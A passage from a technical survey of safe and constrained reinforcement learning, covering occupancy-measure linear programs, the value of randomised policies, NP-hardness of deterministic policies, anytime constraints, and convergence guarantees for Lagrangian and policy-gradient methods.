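Yang and colleagues prove that the region never shrinks and that the value inside it never falls. Each round multiplies the distance between $F$ and the lowest achievable $F$ by at most $\gamma$. In a finite model, the method reaches the optimal policy after finitely many rounds. The method requires the policy to be safe from every state where safety is possible, but this doesn't lower the value from the start state, because the safe actions in one state don't depend on the policy elsewhere.

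The proofs assume that each action has one certain outcome. They should carry over to random outcomes if "safe" means that a violation has probability zero, since the expected discounted number of violations then satisfies the same kind of equation as a value. In experiments on four control tasks, a neural-network version had no violations from any tested starting state, while each competing method had violations on at least one task. The proofs don't cover this version, because its networks only approximate the feasible region.

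### Shields for a bounded probability

A shield is harder to design when the prohibition allows a small probability of the event. An obvious design permits an action when the total risk would stay within the limit if the agent acted as safely as possible afterwards. At the two doorways beside the bathroom, this shield fails in the same way as Makarova and Abbas's test. It permits a quick move at each doorway, each with a risk of 0.06, so the total risk exceeds the limit of 0.1.

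The shield can prevent this by keeping track of a risk allowance $q$. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, it also assigns an allowance $q_{s'}$ to each possible next state, subject to

$$\sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,q_{s'} \le q.$$

A forbidden state needs an allowance of 1, and every other state needs at least the lowest risk any policy can achieve from there. At the first doorway the allowance is 0.1. A quick move ends in the bathroom with probability 0.06, which uses 0.06 of the allowance and leaves $0.04/0.94 \approx 0.043$ for the second doorway. Another quick move would need 0.06, so the shield blocks it.

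By induction on the number of steps, the risk never exceeds the initial allowance. If the allowance is part of the state, the available actions no longer depend on the policy, and Bellman's principle holds again. Chong and colleagues also adjusted the limit during a run, but they calculated the adjustment from a policy they already had. Here the agent chooses how to divide the allowance. However, the allowance can take infinitely many values and the agent can divide it in infinitely many ways, so a practical program has to round.

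### Budgets on expected cost

For a budget on expected total cost, a change of variables removes the local optima. Instead of asking which action the agent takes in each state, the program asks how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. The occupancy measure of a policy is

$$y(s,a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, P_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in $y$, so the best permitted policy solves a linear program, usually credited to Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs:

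$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{y \ge 0}\quad & \sum_{s,a} R(s)\,y(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a y(s,a) = \mathbf 1[s=s_0] + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} T(s',a',s)\,y(s',a') \quad \text{for every } s,\\
& \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,y(s,a) \le d.
\end{aligned}$$

The equations in the second line require the agent's discounted visits to each state $s$ to equal its start there, if any, plus its discounted arrivals. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, state that these equations are necessary and sufficient for $y$ to be the occupancy measure of some policy. That policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $y(s,a)/\sum_{a'} y(s,a')$. Its actions in states it never visits don't matter.

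In a search over occupancy measures, every local optimum is global. Suppose $y_1$ and $y_2$ both satisfy the constraints and $y_2$ earns more reward. Every point on the straight line between them also satisfies the constraints, and reward rises steadily from $y_1$ to $y_2$. A small step from $y_1$ towards $y_2$ is therefore a permitted improvement, so $y_1$ is not a local optimum. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that linear programming solves an MDP in polynomial time if its parameters are rational numbers. A budget adds only one more inequality to the linear program.

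A line between two sets of action probabilities doesn't have this property, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's line search for the drone gained nothing. If the drone instead chose at random before each flight between the safest policy and the one with the highest reward, its expected reward and its probability of compliance would both change linearly with the odds. The safest policy complied more often than the rule required, so some odds would have satisfied the rule and given a higher expected reward.

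### What randomising is worth

A single decision shows why the linear program needs randomised policies. An agent can take a risky action with reward 10 and cost 1, or a safe action with reward 0 and cost 0. Its expected cost must not exceed 0.5. A deterministic agent must choose the safe action and earns 0. If the agent takes the risky action with probability $p$, its expected cost is $p$ and its expected reward is $10p$, so the best permitted policy has $p = 0.5$ and earns 5 on average.

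The agent rarely needs much randomness. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, prove that with $M$ constraints, some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. In a finite model this follows from the linear program, which has $|S| + M$ constraints apart from $y \ge 0$. Some optimal solution has at most that many positive variables, and each visited state has at least one of them. So with a single budget, the agent needs to randomise between two actions in at most one state.

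Even so, the agent may have to randomise every time it returns to that state. Feinberg and Shwartz show that another optimal policy avoids this because, from some time step onward, it is deterministic and no longer depends on time.

Designers have reasons to refuse randomisation even when it improves results. Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* that randomisation makes faults harder to reproduce, that people dislike it in medical applications and that all copies of a product should have the same design. In *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, McMahan (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random.

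Memory can partly replace randomisation. In an example from Delgrange and colleagues, an agent tries to maximise its probability of reaching each of two targets. One deterministic policy without memory reaches both with probability 0.7, and others always reach one target but never the other. A deterministic policy that remembers whether it has already visited a particular state reaches the first target with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.8.

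### Thresholds on the probability of an event

The linear program also works for a rule such as $P_{\ge\lambda}(\Phi\ U\ \Psi)$ if the agent's goal is a probability or an undiscounted total. Multi-objective model checking uses this to find a single policy that meets several requirements. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues developed it for combinations of requirements in LTL, the logic for single runs, in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008). Forejt and colleagues added expected rewards in 2011.

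The program first adds a record of progress to the agent's state. For $\Phi\ U\ \Psi$ the record needs only three values (undecided, succeeded and failed), but more complicated formulas need an automaton. Satisfying the formula then means reaching certain states, and the probability of reaching them equals the expected number of first arrivals. Undiscounted visits satisfy the same flow equations with $\gamma = 1$, so each threshold becomes a linear inequality. Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain in their review that the resulting policies need memory of which requirements the run has already met and of its progress towards the others.

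If the number of requirements is fixed, the running time is polynomial in the size of the model, according to Delgrange and colleagues. It can grow exponentially with the number of requirements.

Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, solve a related problem, in which the agent maximises the probability of completing a task while keeping the probability of meeting another requirement at or above a threshold. Whenever a run completes the task or meets the requirement, a finite part of the run must be enough to show it. They prove that some optimal policy balances the two aims until the run achieves one of them, then pursues only the other. They compute this policy with a linear program.

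Their smallest example requires an agent to visit a checkpoint with probability at least 0.9 while it tries to reach a goal as often as possible. It starts in one of two places with equal probability:

- From the first place, the agent can try repeatedly for the checkpoint, with a chance of 0.1 each time. After visiting it, the agent returns and can go on to the goal.
- From the second place, it must choose between the checkpoint and the goal.

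The goal is a dead end, so an agent that goes there first never visits the checkpoint. The best policy waits for the checkpoint when it starts at the first location. At the second location, it chooses the goal with probability 0.2. It reaches the checkpoint with probability 0.9 and the goal with probability 0.6. A deterministic policy can reach the goal with probability at most 0.5, because it must always choose the checkpoint at the second location.

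A policy without memory can't reach 0.6 either, as Xuan and Wang show, but it can come as close as desired. At the first place, it can leave for the goal with a tiny probability at each step, so that it almost always visits the checkpoint first. The long delay doesn't matter in this example because neither probability is discounted.

Omega-regular requirements, such as "return to the charger again and again", concern infinite runs. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025), the agent first maximises the probability of meeting such a requirement, then chooses the policy with the highest average reward among those that achieve this maximum. The proofs concern a class of requirements that the best policy meets with probability either 0 or 1, so they involve no probability threshold between 0 and 1.

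### Discounted reward with an undiscounted rule

None of this directly solves the problem of Makarova and Abbas, who leave global optimality as an open challenge. Their policies are deterministic, and because their reward is discounted but their rule is not, a single occupancy measure can't represent both.

Discounting the rule as well would change its meaning. With $\gamma = 0.9$, reaching the kitchen after two steps would count as only 0.81 of a success, so an agent could fail a threshold of 0.9 even though it always gets there. A discounted rule of avoidance would be too lenient, since a violation far in the future would hardly count.

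The mismatch can also mean that no best randomised policy exists. The robot in the earlier example earns 1 for each step in the living room, with a discount factor of 0.9, and must reach the kitchen with probability at least 0.9. If it stays with probability $p$ at each step, where $p$ is below 1, it is certain to reach the kitchen eventually, and its value is $1/(1-0.9p)$. This approaches 10 as $p$ approaches 1, but a value of exactly 10 would require staying forever, which breaks the rule. Deterministic policies without memory don't have this problem, because there are only finitely many of them. The best permitted one goes to the kitchen at once and earns 1.

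If the agent may use both memory and randomisation, linear programming can still come arbitrarily close to the highest possible value:

1. Choose a number of steps $T$ so large that rewards after step $T$ can change the value by at most $\epsilon$.
2. For the first $T$ steps, give each step its own variables, so that the program can discount rewards without discounting probabilities.
3. After step $T$, let the agent follow whichever policy gives the highest probability of compliance.

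The result is a permitted policy whose value is at most $2\epsilon$ below that of any other permitted policy. In the living room, the robot could stay for 44 steps and then leave, which earns 9.9. The program's size grows in proportion to $T$, which must increase as the discount factor approaches 1. The discounting mismatch is therefore not the main obstacle.

For deterministic policies, Kalagarla and colleagues use two occupancy measures, a discounted one for the reward and an undiscounted one for the rule. Both must come from the same policy, and this condition isn't linear. They therefore add a variable for each state-action pair, equal to 1 if the policy takes that action in that state and 0 otherwise. If the variable is 0, both measures must be 0 for that pair. This gives a mixed-integer linear program, which standard solvers can handle, although the running time may grow exponentially.

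Kalagarla and colleagues treat only rules that must hold with probability 1. For general LTL formulas this restriction matters, because their translation into a reachability problem can overstate a lower probability. Rules of the form $\Phi\ U\ \Psi$ are simpler, and a small change extends the program to any threshold $\lambda$. Let $x(s,a)$ be the undiscounted visits before the run has succeeded or failed. The program requires that

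$$\sum_a x(s,a) \le \mathbf 1[s=s_0] + \sum_{s',a'} T(s',a',s)\,x(s',a')$$

in each undecided state, and that the total flow into $\Psi$ is at least $\lambda$. The inequality replaces an equation because a permitted policy may wander forever on some runs, and the visits on those runs would be infinite. Discarding flow can only lower the computed probability of success, so the program never accepts a forbidden policy. It also accepts every permitted one, since the true flow into $\Psi$ is always possible. It would therefore find the best permitted deterministic policy on the six-state grid for any threshold.

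On that grid, one can also calculate how much value is lost by requiring a deterministic policy. With the threshold at 0.3, the best deterministic policy without memory is worth 78.71, and the lottery between two policies described earlier is worth about 134.3. No permitted policy of any kind does better. Suppose the robot received a bonus of 154.7 for reaching $s_2$. Both policies in the lottery would then earn about 180.7, and comparing the alternatives step by step shows that no policy can earn more. A permitted policy worth more than 134.3 without the bonus would collect at least 46.4 in expected bonuses, so its total would exceed that maximum.

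A deterministic robot with a little memory can recover part of the difference. It first tries to go east. If the move fails, it goes south at the start state instead. At $s_1$ it goes south, and at $s_4$ it goes west. With this policy it reaches $s_2$ with probability 0.32 and earns 111.0. Its randomness comes from the chance that the first move fails.

### Why the best deterministic policy is hard to find

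Feinberg proved in 2000 that finding the best deterministic policy under a budget on expected discounted cost is NP-hard. Similarly, Delgrange and colleagues prove that deciding whether a deterministic policy without memory can reach two targets with given probabilities is NP-complete. This means that the problem is NP-hard but a proposed solution is easy to check.

The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the whole numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ add up to exactly $z$. Let $A$ be the sum of all the numbers. The agent first moves to state $s_i$ with probability $a_i/A$, then chooses one of two targets. A deterministic policy sends all of $s_i$'s probability to the same target, so it can reach the first target with probability at least $z/A$ and the second with probability at least $1 - z/A$ only if some of the numbers add up to exactly $z$.

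Delgrange and colleagues mention an earlier claim, made without proof, that this kind of hardness extends to PCTL. A small change to Delgrange and colleagues' construction proves hardness for the problem of Makarova and Abbas. The first target keeps its threshold of $z/A$, and the second gives a reward of 1 per step. The agent always reaches a target after two steps, so its discounted reward is proportional to the probability of reaching the second target. The best permitted value equals the upper limit set by the threshold only if some of the numbers add up to $z$. A polynomial-time method for finding the best permitted deterministic policy would therefore solve every subset-sum problem.

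In the same construction, a local search can stop before it reaches the best permitted policy. Suppose the robot finds the person in the bedroom with probability $\tfrac{3}{14}$, in the study with probability $\tfrac{5}{14}$ and in the garden with probability $\tfrac{6}{14}$. In each case it can take her to breakfast or tidy the house, and only tidying earns a reward. It must go to breakfast with probability at least $\tfrac{8}{14}$. The best permitted policy is to tidy only when she is in the garden. If the search starts with a policy that always chooses breakfast and considers the bedroom first, it switches to tidying there. Switching to tidying in either of the other cases as well would make breakfast too unlikely, so the search stops at half the best permitted value.

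NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many practical models are easier. Delgrange and colleagues used mixed-integer programming to compute the achievable trade-offs for 13 benchmarks, some with tens of thousands of states. These benchmarks often had more than $10^{10\,000}$ deterministic policies, too many to check one by one.

### Limits that every run must respect

A car must never use more fuel than its tank holds, whatever its average consumption. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call such a rule an anytime constraint. It requires the total cost so far to stay within the budget at every step, with probability 1.

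The agent has to remember how much of a limited resource it has used. Suppose a car starts a trip with one unit of fuel, and the first leg uses either none or one unit, with equal probability. On the second leg, the agent can take a rewarding detour that uses one unit. If it doesn't check the fuel gauge, it must always skip the detour, because the car may have no fuel left. If it does check, it can take the detour whenever the first leg used no fuel, which is half the time.

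Randomising doesn't help here. Every run that a permitted randomised policy can produce stays within the budget, so at each random choice the agent can take whichever of the policy's possible actions has the highest value. These problems therefore remain hard even when randomised policies are allowed, whereas with expected budgets the hardness comes from requiring deterministic policies.

McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy is NP-complete even with one state and two actions. At each step the agent takes or leaves an item that has a value and a weight. Under the best policy, it takes the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, which is the knapsack problem. The result is less surprising than it sounds, because rewards and costs may differ from step to step. If they are the same at every step, the proof needs more states than steps.

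With two or more such limits, even finding a permitted policy is NP-hard, because the subset-sum problem can be reduced to it. Given numbers that total $A$, one limit keeps the sum of the numbers taken to at most $z$, and another keeps the sum of those left out to at most $A - z$. A policy satisfies both only if the numbers it takes add up to exactly $z$. An algorithm that works by improving a permitted policy may therefore lack one to start from.

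According to McMahan, a single limit on the probability of overspending can make it just as hard to find a permitted deterministic policy. The first step of Makarova and Abbas's algorithm still easily finds a policy with the highest compliance, because their rules refer only to states. A spending limit is different because the state might not include total spending.

Recording the total cost so far in the state makes the problem an ordinary MDP. McMahan and Zhu build the new states forwards from the start, adding only totals the agent can reach through actions sure to stay within the budget. Ordinary policy improvement then finds the best permitted policy. The method is practical when costs are coarse, such as whole litres of fuel. With very precise costs, the number of different totals can grow exponentially.

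### Near-optimal policies in polynomial time

When an exact solution would take too long, a program can give up a little reward or exceed the cost limit slightly. McMahan and Zhu allow it to exceed the limit. Their approximation rounds each total cost down, so it never excludes the best policy. It achieves the optimal value but may exceed the limit by a small amount that the designer chooses. It runs in polynomial time if the largest possible cost isn't too large relative to the model or the limit. A designer who needs to stay within the original limit can give the program a lower one, but the guarantee on value is then weaker.

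McMahan's method instead satisfies the limit exactly and gives up a little reward. For a single constraint, it finds a deterministic policy whose value is as close to the best as desired, in time polynomial in the size of the model and in the required precision. It covers budgets on expected cost, limits on the final total in every run, and anytime constraints. An earlier scheme for expected costs relied on strong assumptions, including a constant number of steps.

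The method turns the problem round and looks for the lowest cost at which the agent can earn a given value. Each state comes with a demand $v$, the value that the agent still has to earn from there. The agent chooses an action $a$ and a demand $v_{s'}$ for each possible next state such that

$$r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,v_{s'} \ge v.$$

Once the demands are fixed, the agent can minimise cost in each next state separately, so the program can work backwards from the last step. The best permitted value is the highest demand at the start whose lowest cost is within the budget. Demands play the same role as a shield's risk allowances, but rounding them is safer because an error in a demand loses some reward without breaking the constraint.

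A quick move adds 1 at the first doorway and 5 at the second. The program finds that the robot can gain 5 at a risk of 0.06. To gain more, the robot would have to move quickly at both doorways, which raises the risk to about 0.12, above the limit of 0.1. The best permitted policy is therefore to move quickly only at the second doorway.

The number of ways to choose demands for the next states grows exponentially with the number of those states. McMahan avoids enumerating them by assigning demands to one state at a time and keeping a rounded running total of the value they provide. The rounding errors accumulate over states and steps, and the proof shows how fine the rounding must be to keep the total error small.

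The method also seems to apply to the rules of Makarova and Abbas. A designer can give a cost of 1 to the first violation, so that expected cost equals the probability of violation. The method can handle discounting because it lets rewards differ from step to step, and after enough steps the agent can switch to the policy with the highest compliance. The resulting policy would be deterministic but need memory, because it depends on the time and the current demand. It would be at least nearly as good as the best deterministic policy without memory, and considerably better on the six-state grid.

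No such scheme can work for every prohibition unless P = NP. McMahan and Zhu prove that, with two anytime constraints, finding a permitted policy with any useful guarantee on its value is NP-hard. McMahan reports the same hardness for limits on the probability of exceeding a budget.

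## What do gradient-based methods guarantee?

A linear program over occupancy measures needs a variable for every pair of state and action, which is impossible for a robot that sees through a camera. Designers usually describe the policy by adjustable parameters instead, such as the weights of a neural network. The agent then changes the parameters a little at a time in the direction that raises expected reward fastest, called the gradient. For some classes of policy, this method provably doesn't get stuck as easily as an algorithm that switches one action at a time, even though it also moves in small steps.

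### Hidden convexity

A function is concave if its graph never dips below the straight line between two of its points. On a convex set, every local maximum of a concave function is global, but expected reward is not concave in the action probabilities. Suppose a robot earns 1 only if it turns left at two successive junctions, which it does with probabilities $p$ and $q$. Its expected reward is $pq$. This is 0 if it never turns left and 1 if it always does, but at the midpoint, $p = q = 0.5$, it is 0.25, which is below the average of 0.5. Expected cost behaves in the same way, so the set of permitted policies need not be convex either.

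Reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, however, as the linear program showed. Let $y$ be the occupancy measure of the current permitted policy $\pi$ and $y^*$ that of the best one. For $t$ between 0 and 1, define

$$y_t = (1-t)\,y + t\,y^*, \qquad \pi_t(a \mid s) = \frac{y_t(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} y_t(s,a')}.$$

Every policy $\pi_t$ is permitted, and its value rises steadily with $t$. As $t$ shrinks to zero, $\pi_t$ approaches $\pi$ in each state that $\pi$ visits. If $\pi$ visits every state, there are therefore better permitted policies arbitrarily close to it, and it can't be a local optimum unless it is already the best. This property is called hidden convexity. It requires four assumptions:

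- The model is finite, and the agent may randomise, with separately adjustable action probabilities in each state (a "tabular" policy).
- The constraint limits an expected total cost, discounted at the same rate as the reward.
- The current policy visits every state. A designer can guarantee this by giving every state some probability of being the start state.
- The transition probabilities are fixed.

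The earlier example of the robot that sits in the living room, and would stand idle if it were in the kitchen, shows why the policy must visit every state. Under the mixture $\pi_t$, the robot makes breakfast in the kitchen however small $t$ is, so $\pi_t$ doesn't approach the idle policy as $t$ shrinks. The idle policy remains a local optimum even for a method that may randomise.

Randomising does remove the worst trap on the six-state grid. When the robot had to reach $s_2$ with probability at least 0.15, the repaired switching algorithm stopped at a policy worth 78.71, which reaches $s_2$ half the time. Let the robot now go south at the start state with probability $p$ instead of always going east. It then reaches $s_2$ with probability

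$$\frac{0.3 - 0.25p}{0.6 + 0.4p}.$$

This stays above 0.15 until $p$ is about 0.68, and the value rises all the way to 147.5, close to the 149.77 of the best deterministic policy. The general argument doesn't cover this grid, where the rule is undiscounted and the robot always starts in the same state, but a gradual change is enough here.

*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar mixture to show that if every best unconstrained policy exceeds the budget, the best permitted randomised policy uses all of it. A permitted policy with budget to spare can always improve by mixing in a little of a best unconstrained policy. The best permitted deterministic policy may not use the whole budget, as the grid with its threshold of 0.3 showed.

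### The Lagrangian method

Most gradient methods for constrained problems use a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, which sets a price per unit of cost. Let $C_\pi$ be the expected total cost of a policy and $d$ the budget. The Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_\pi(s_0) + \lambda\,(d - C_\pi).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, finding the policy that maximises $L$ means solving an ordinary MDP with reward $R - \lambda c$. Call this maximum $D(\lambda)$. For any permitted policy the added term is at least zero, so $D(\lambda)$ is never below the best permitted value. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest $D(\lambda)$ and the best permitted value.

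Take the earlier choice between a risky action with reward 10 and cost 1 and a safe action with neither, under a budget of 0.5. Here

$$D(\lambda) = \max(0,\,10-\lambda) + 0.5\lambda,$$

which is lowest at $\lambda = 10$, where it equals 5. The best randomised policy also earns 5, so the gap is zero. The best deterministic policy earns 0, so for an agent that may not randomise the gap is 5.

Paternain and colleagues (2019) proved that the gap is zero for constrained MDPs with randomised policies, provided that some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare. This condition is called strict feasibility, or Slater's condition. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, also cite Altman's 1999 book for the result. The reason is again that policies can be mixed. Let $v(d)$ be the best permitted value with budget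 $d$. Mixing the best policies for two budgets achieves the average of their values at the average of their costs, so $v$ is concave. Some straight line therefore touches $v$ at $d$ and lies nowhere below it. If its slope is $\lambda^*$, every policy satisfies

$$V_\pi(s_0) \le v(C_\pi) \le v(d) + \lambda^*(C_\pi - d),$$

which rearranges to $L(\pi,\lambda^*) \le v(d)$. So $D(\lambda^*)$ is no higher than the best permitted value, and the gap is zero.

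If some policy stays under the budget by a margin $\xi$ (strict feasibility), the slope $\lambda^*$ is finite. Ding and colleagues show that it is at most the gap between the best permitted value and that policy's value, divided by $\xi$. For the risky action, this bound is $(5-0)/0.5 = 10$, which equals $\lambda^*$.

A rule that an event must never happen has a budget of zero and leaves no margin. In a finite model the duality gap is still zero, because the problem is a linear program, but the multiplier is no longer bounded. Convergence proofs that rely on this bound don't apply to absolute prohibitions, which are simpler to enforce by deleting the unsafe actions.

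Ties are still a problem when the gap is zero, as they are with penalties. At $\lambda = 10$, an agent that maximises $L$ may always choose the risky action and use twice the budget.

### The average policy and the last one

A primal-dual method adjusts the policy and the multiplier together. At each step it changes the policy to raise $V_\pi(s_0) - \lambda C_\pi$, then raises $\lambda$ if the cost is over budget or lowers it, but never below zero, if the cost is under budget. Ding and colleagues analyse a version that uses the natural policy gradient. For tabular policies, the policy update multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

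At least one gradient-based method is proven to keep both the average shortfall in reward and the average violation after $T$ steps to at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{T}$. To reduce this bound tenfold, the agent needs a hundred times as many steps. The rate doesn't depend on the number of states or actions, and the starting policy can be arbitrary. The result assumes strict feasibility and exact gradients. If the agent has to estimate gradients from experience, the number of runs it needs for an error of $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon^4$.

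This guarantee covers the average over all $T$ policies, not the last one. A method that alternated between always taking the risky action and never taking it would meet the limit exactly on average, but half of its policies would reach twice the limit and the other half would earn no reward. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, show the natural-gradient method oscillating on a problem with only two actions. They note that using the average requires storing every policy and drawing one at random, and the one drawn may badly break the constraint.

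Averaging the action probabilities instead is unreliable. In *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of average on randomly generated constrained MDPs, and only the average of the occupancy measures converged to a near-optimal policy.

To obtain a guarantee for the final policy, Lu and colleagues add a small reward for randomness, namely $\tau$ times the entropy of the agent's action probabilities. This breaks ties. In the example, the agent now takes the risky action with probability

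$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(10-\lambda)/\tau}},$$

so a multiplier of exactly 10 gives $p = 0.5$, the best permitted policy. With $\tau = 0.1$, lowering the multiplier to 9.9 raises $p$ to 0.73. The smaller $\tau$ is, the more sharply the policy reacts to the multiplier and the smaller the method's steps must be. A larger $\tau$ allows bigger steps but moves the policy further from the true optimum.

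Their proofs cover several constraints at once and don't assume that every state is a possible start state. They count policy-gradient evaluations and treat the gradients as exact.

| Method | Policy covered | Evaluations for error $\epsilon$, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues' natural gradient method | average | $1/\epsilon^2$ |
| An earlier method for tasks with a fixed number of steps | last | $1/\epsilon^{10}$ |
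| Lu and colleagues, one policy step per multiplier step | last | $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ |
| Lu and colleagues, two policy steps per multiplier step | last | $1/\epsilon^{2.75}$ |
| Lu and colleagues, policy solved accurately before each multiplier step | last | $1/\epsilon^2$ |

The rates in the third and fourth rows hold only if the method solves the first policy problem accurately before it begins to alternate. Some earlier methods take a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of $1/\epsilon$, but they assume every state is a possible start state and have other limitations, such as handling only one constraint.

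The error $\epsilon$ applies to the constraint too, so the final policy may exceed the budget slightly. The faster versions build this in by adding $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\lambda^2$ to $D(\lambda)$, which penalises large multipliers. At the minimum, a positive multiplier then comes with a violation of exactly $\mu\lambda$. With a multiplier of 10 and $\mu = 0.001$, the policy exceeds the budget by 0.01. A designer who can't accept this has to train with a slightly smaller budget.

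### Learning a deterministic policy by gradient

A gradient method can't move gradually from one deterministic choice to another if the actions are separate options, such as "east" and "south". If the actions are quantities, such as a steering angle, the method can train a noisy policy and remove the noise afterwards. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025) study this approach in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, adding noise either to every action or to the parameters of a deterministic policy.

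The method's last policy provably converges to the best permitted one. Under further conditions, it converges to the best permitted deterministic policy once the noise is switched off. The method handles several constraints and continuous states. The proof relies on gradient domination, which roughly means that the gradient can be small only where the objective is near its best value. This assumption itself rules out bad local optima. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard in finite models, so the assumption presumably excludes many hard problems.

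Removing the noise can also change whether a policy is permitted. Suppose a push with a force above 1 is risky but earns more, and at most 60% of pushes may be risky. The best noisy policy aims for a force slightly above 1, and the noise brings 40% of its pushes below 1. Without the noise, every push is risky and the policy is no longer permitted. A guarantee for the deterministic policy therefore requires a limit on how much the noise affects reward and cost.

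An alternative approach learns a deterministic policy directly and relies on randomness in the environment for exploration. Montenegro and colleagues describe a 2025 method of this kind that handles one constraint. The experience it needs grows as $1/\epsilon^{18}$, a rate they consider unsatisfactory.

### Neural networks

A neural network uses the same weights in many states, so it can't adjust its action probabilities separately in each one. Suppose a robot's network can't tell two successive junctions apart and turns left with probability $p$ at both. It earns 4 for turning left twice, 3 for turning right twice and nothing otherwise. Its expected reward is

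$$4p^2 + 3(1-p)^2,$$

which falls as $p$ rises from 0 to $\tfrac37$. Always turning right is therefore a local optimum, even with no prohibition. Choosing between the two good routes by lottery would raise the reward steadily, but no single value of $p$ reproduces the lottery. Fan and colleagues make the same point in general. The geometry of occupancy measures remains convex, but the network's parameters may create additional local optima.

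The duality gap can still be small if the network is flexible enough. Suppose that for every randomised policy the network can represent another whose value differs by at most $\nu_r$ and whose cost differs by at most $\nu_c$. Let the network imitate the best policy for the smaller budget $d - \nu_c$. The imitation stays within $d$, and its value is at least $v(d-\nu_c) - \nu_r$. Because $v$ is concave, the smaller budget lowers the best value by at most $\lambda'\nu_c$, where $\lambda'$ is the multiplier for that budget. Restricting the policies can't raise $D(\lambda)$, so the duality gap is at most

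$$\nu_r + \lambda'\nu_c.$$

The same bound applies to a language model that should give useful answers while keeping expected harm under a limit. If each answer counts as a single action, expected usefulness and expected harm are linear in the probabilities of the answers, and a model that could represent every distribution over answers would have no gap. But the bound concerns only the best multiplier and the best policy the network can represent, and training may not find them.

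For neural networks, the usual guarantee is convergence to a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point. This is a permitted policy at which a non-negative multiple of the cost gradient cancels the reward gradient, and the multiple is zero if the policy doesn't use the whole budget. To first order, no small permitted change improves such a policy. It can be the global optimum, a local optimum or a point from which a slightly longer step would improve the policy.

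Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, aim for KKT points because the general problem is NP-hard. Their method takes the step closest to the reward gradient that keeps the cost from rising faster than a set limit, which tightens as the policy approaches the budget. With enough runs per update, a permitted policy stays permitted during training with any chosen probability below 1.

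Constrained Policy Optimization also improves a permitted policy in small steps. At each step, it searches near the current policy for the one with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within a limit. The estimates assume that the agent will visit each state as often as before, so they are accurate only for small changes. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés point out that an exact update would keep every policy within the limit, but that the practical version uses further approximations and may exceed it. Ding and colleagues list Constrained Policy Optimization among the methods without a theoretical guarantee of finding the best permitted policy.

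*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) introduces a method of the same name that adapts the policy quickly and the multiplier slowly. Its proof assumes that every local minimum of the cost is permitted, so that a large enough multiplier can always push the agent into the permitted set. For a robot that must limit the force its motors use, a policy of using no force might satisfy this assumption. But the assumption doesn't concern reward, and the theorem guarantees only that the method converges to a permitted policy. Tessler and colleagues remark that convexity might guarantee the best permitted policy, but that constraints in practice aren't convex.

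One of their experiments shows the difference. In a simulated walking task, average motor torque had to stay below 25%. The method reached a torque of 25.2%, just over the limit, and a reward of 591.6. Training with no penalty gave a torque of 24.6%, within the limit, and a reward of 3364.1. If these averages are representative, the method missed a permitted policy that earned more than five times as much. In most of the other tasks, the method did better than fixed penalties that kept the torque within the limit.

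Current work concentrates on making training more stable. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) argues that the multiplier in a primal-dual method reacts too late, so the policy is unsafe while the multiplier is small and overcautious once it has grown. Its method adds an immediate correction whenever the policy exceeds the budget. The correction is weaker where cost changes steeply with the parameters, since a large step there would overshoot. It is zero at permitted policies, so it leaves the KKT points unchanged. On navigation and locomotion tasks the method returned to safety faster than its competitors, but it is guaranteed to converge only to approximate KKT points of an estimated problem.

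Fan and colleagues use the fact that the best permitted policy often uses up the whole cost budget. Their method splits each step into one part that raises reward without changing cost and another that moves the cost towards the budget from either side. If training converges, the limit is a stationary point on the boundary. The method seems risky if the designer doesn't know whether the budget rules out the best unconstrained policy. If it doesn't, moving towards the boundary may only reduce reward.

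### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

Hidden convexity also disappears when the agent must prepare for more than one set of transition probabilities. In a robust constrained MDP, a policy must satisfy the limit under the worst model in a given set, and its objective is also evaluated under the worst model, which may be a different one. A policy that mixes two occupancy measures correctly in one model generally doesn't do so in another, because the correct action probabilities depend on how often each of the two original policies visits a state, and that changes with the model.

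A small example, which is not in the literature cited here, shows the effect. A robot starts in room A or room B with equal probability and can act boldly or carefully in each. It tries to avoid being late, must limit disturbance, and doesn't know which of two floor plans is correct.

- **Plan 1.** Acting boldly in B gets it there on time, and acting boldly in A takes it to B. Otherwise it is late, at a cost of 1. It never disturbs anyone.
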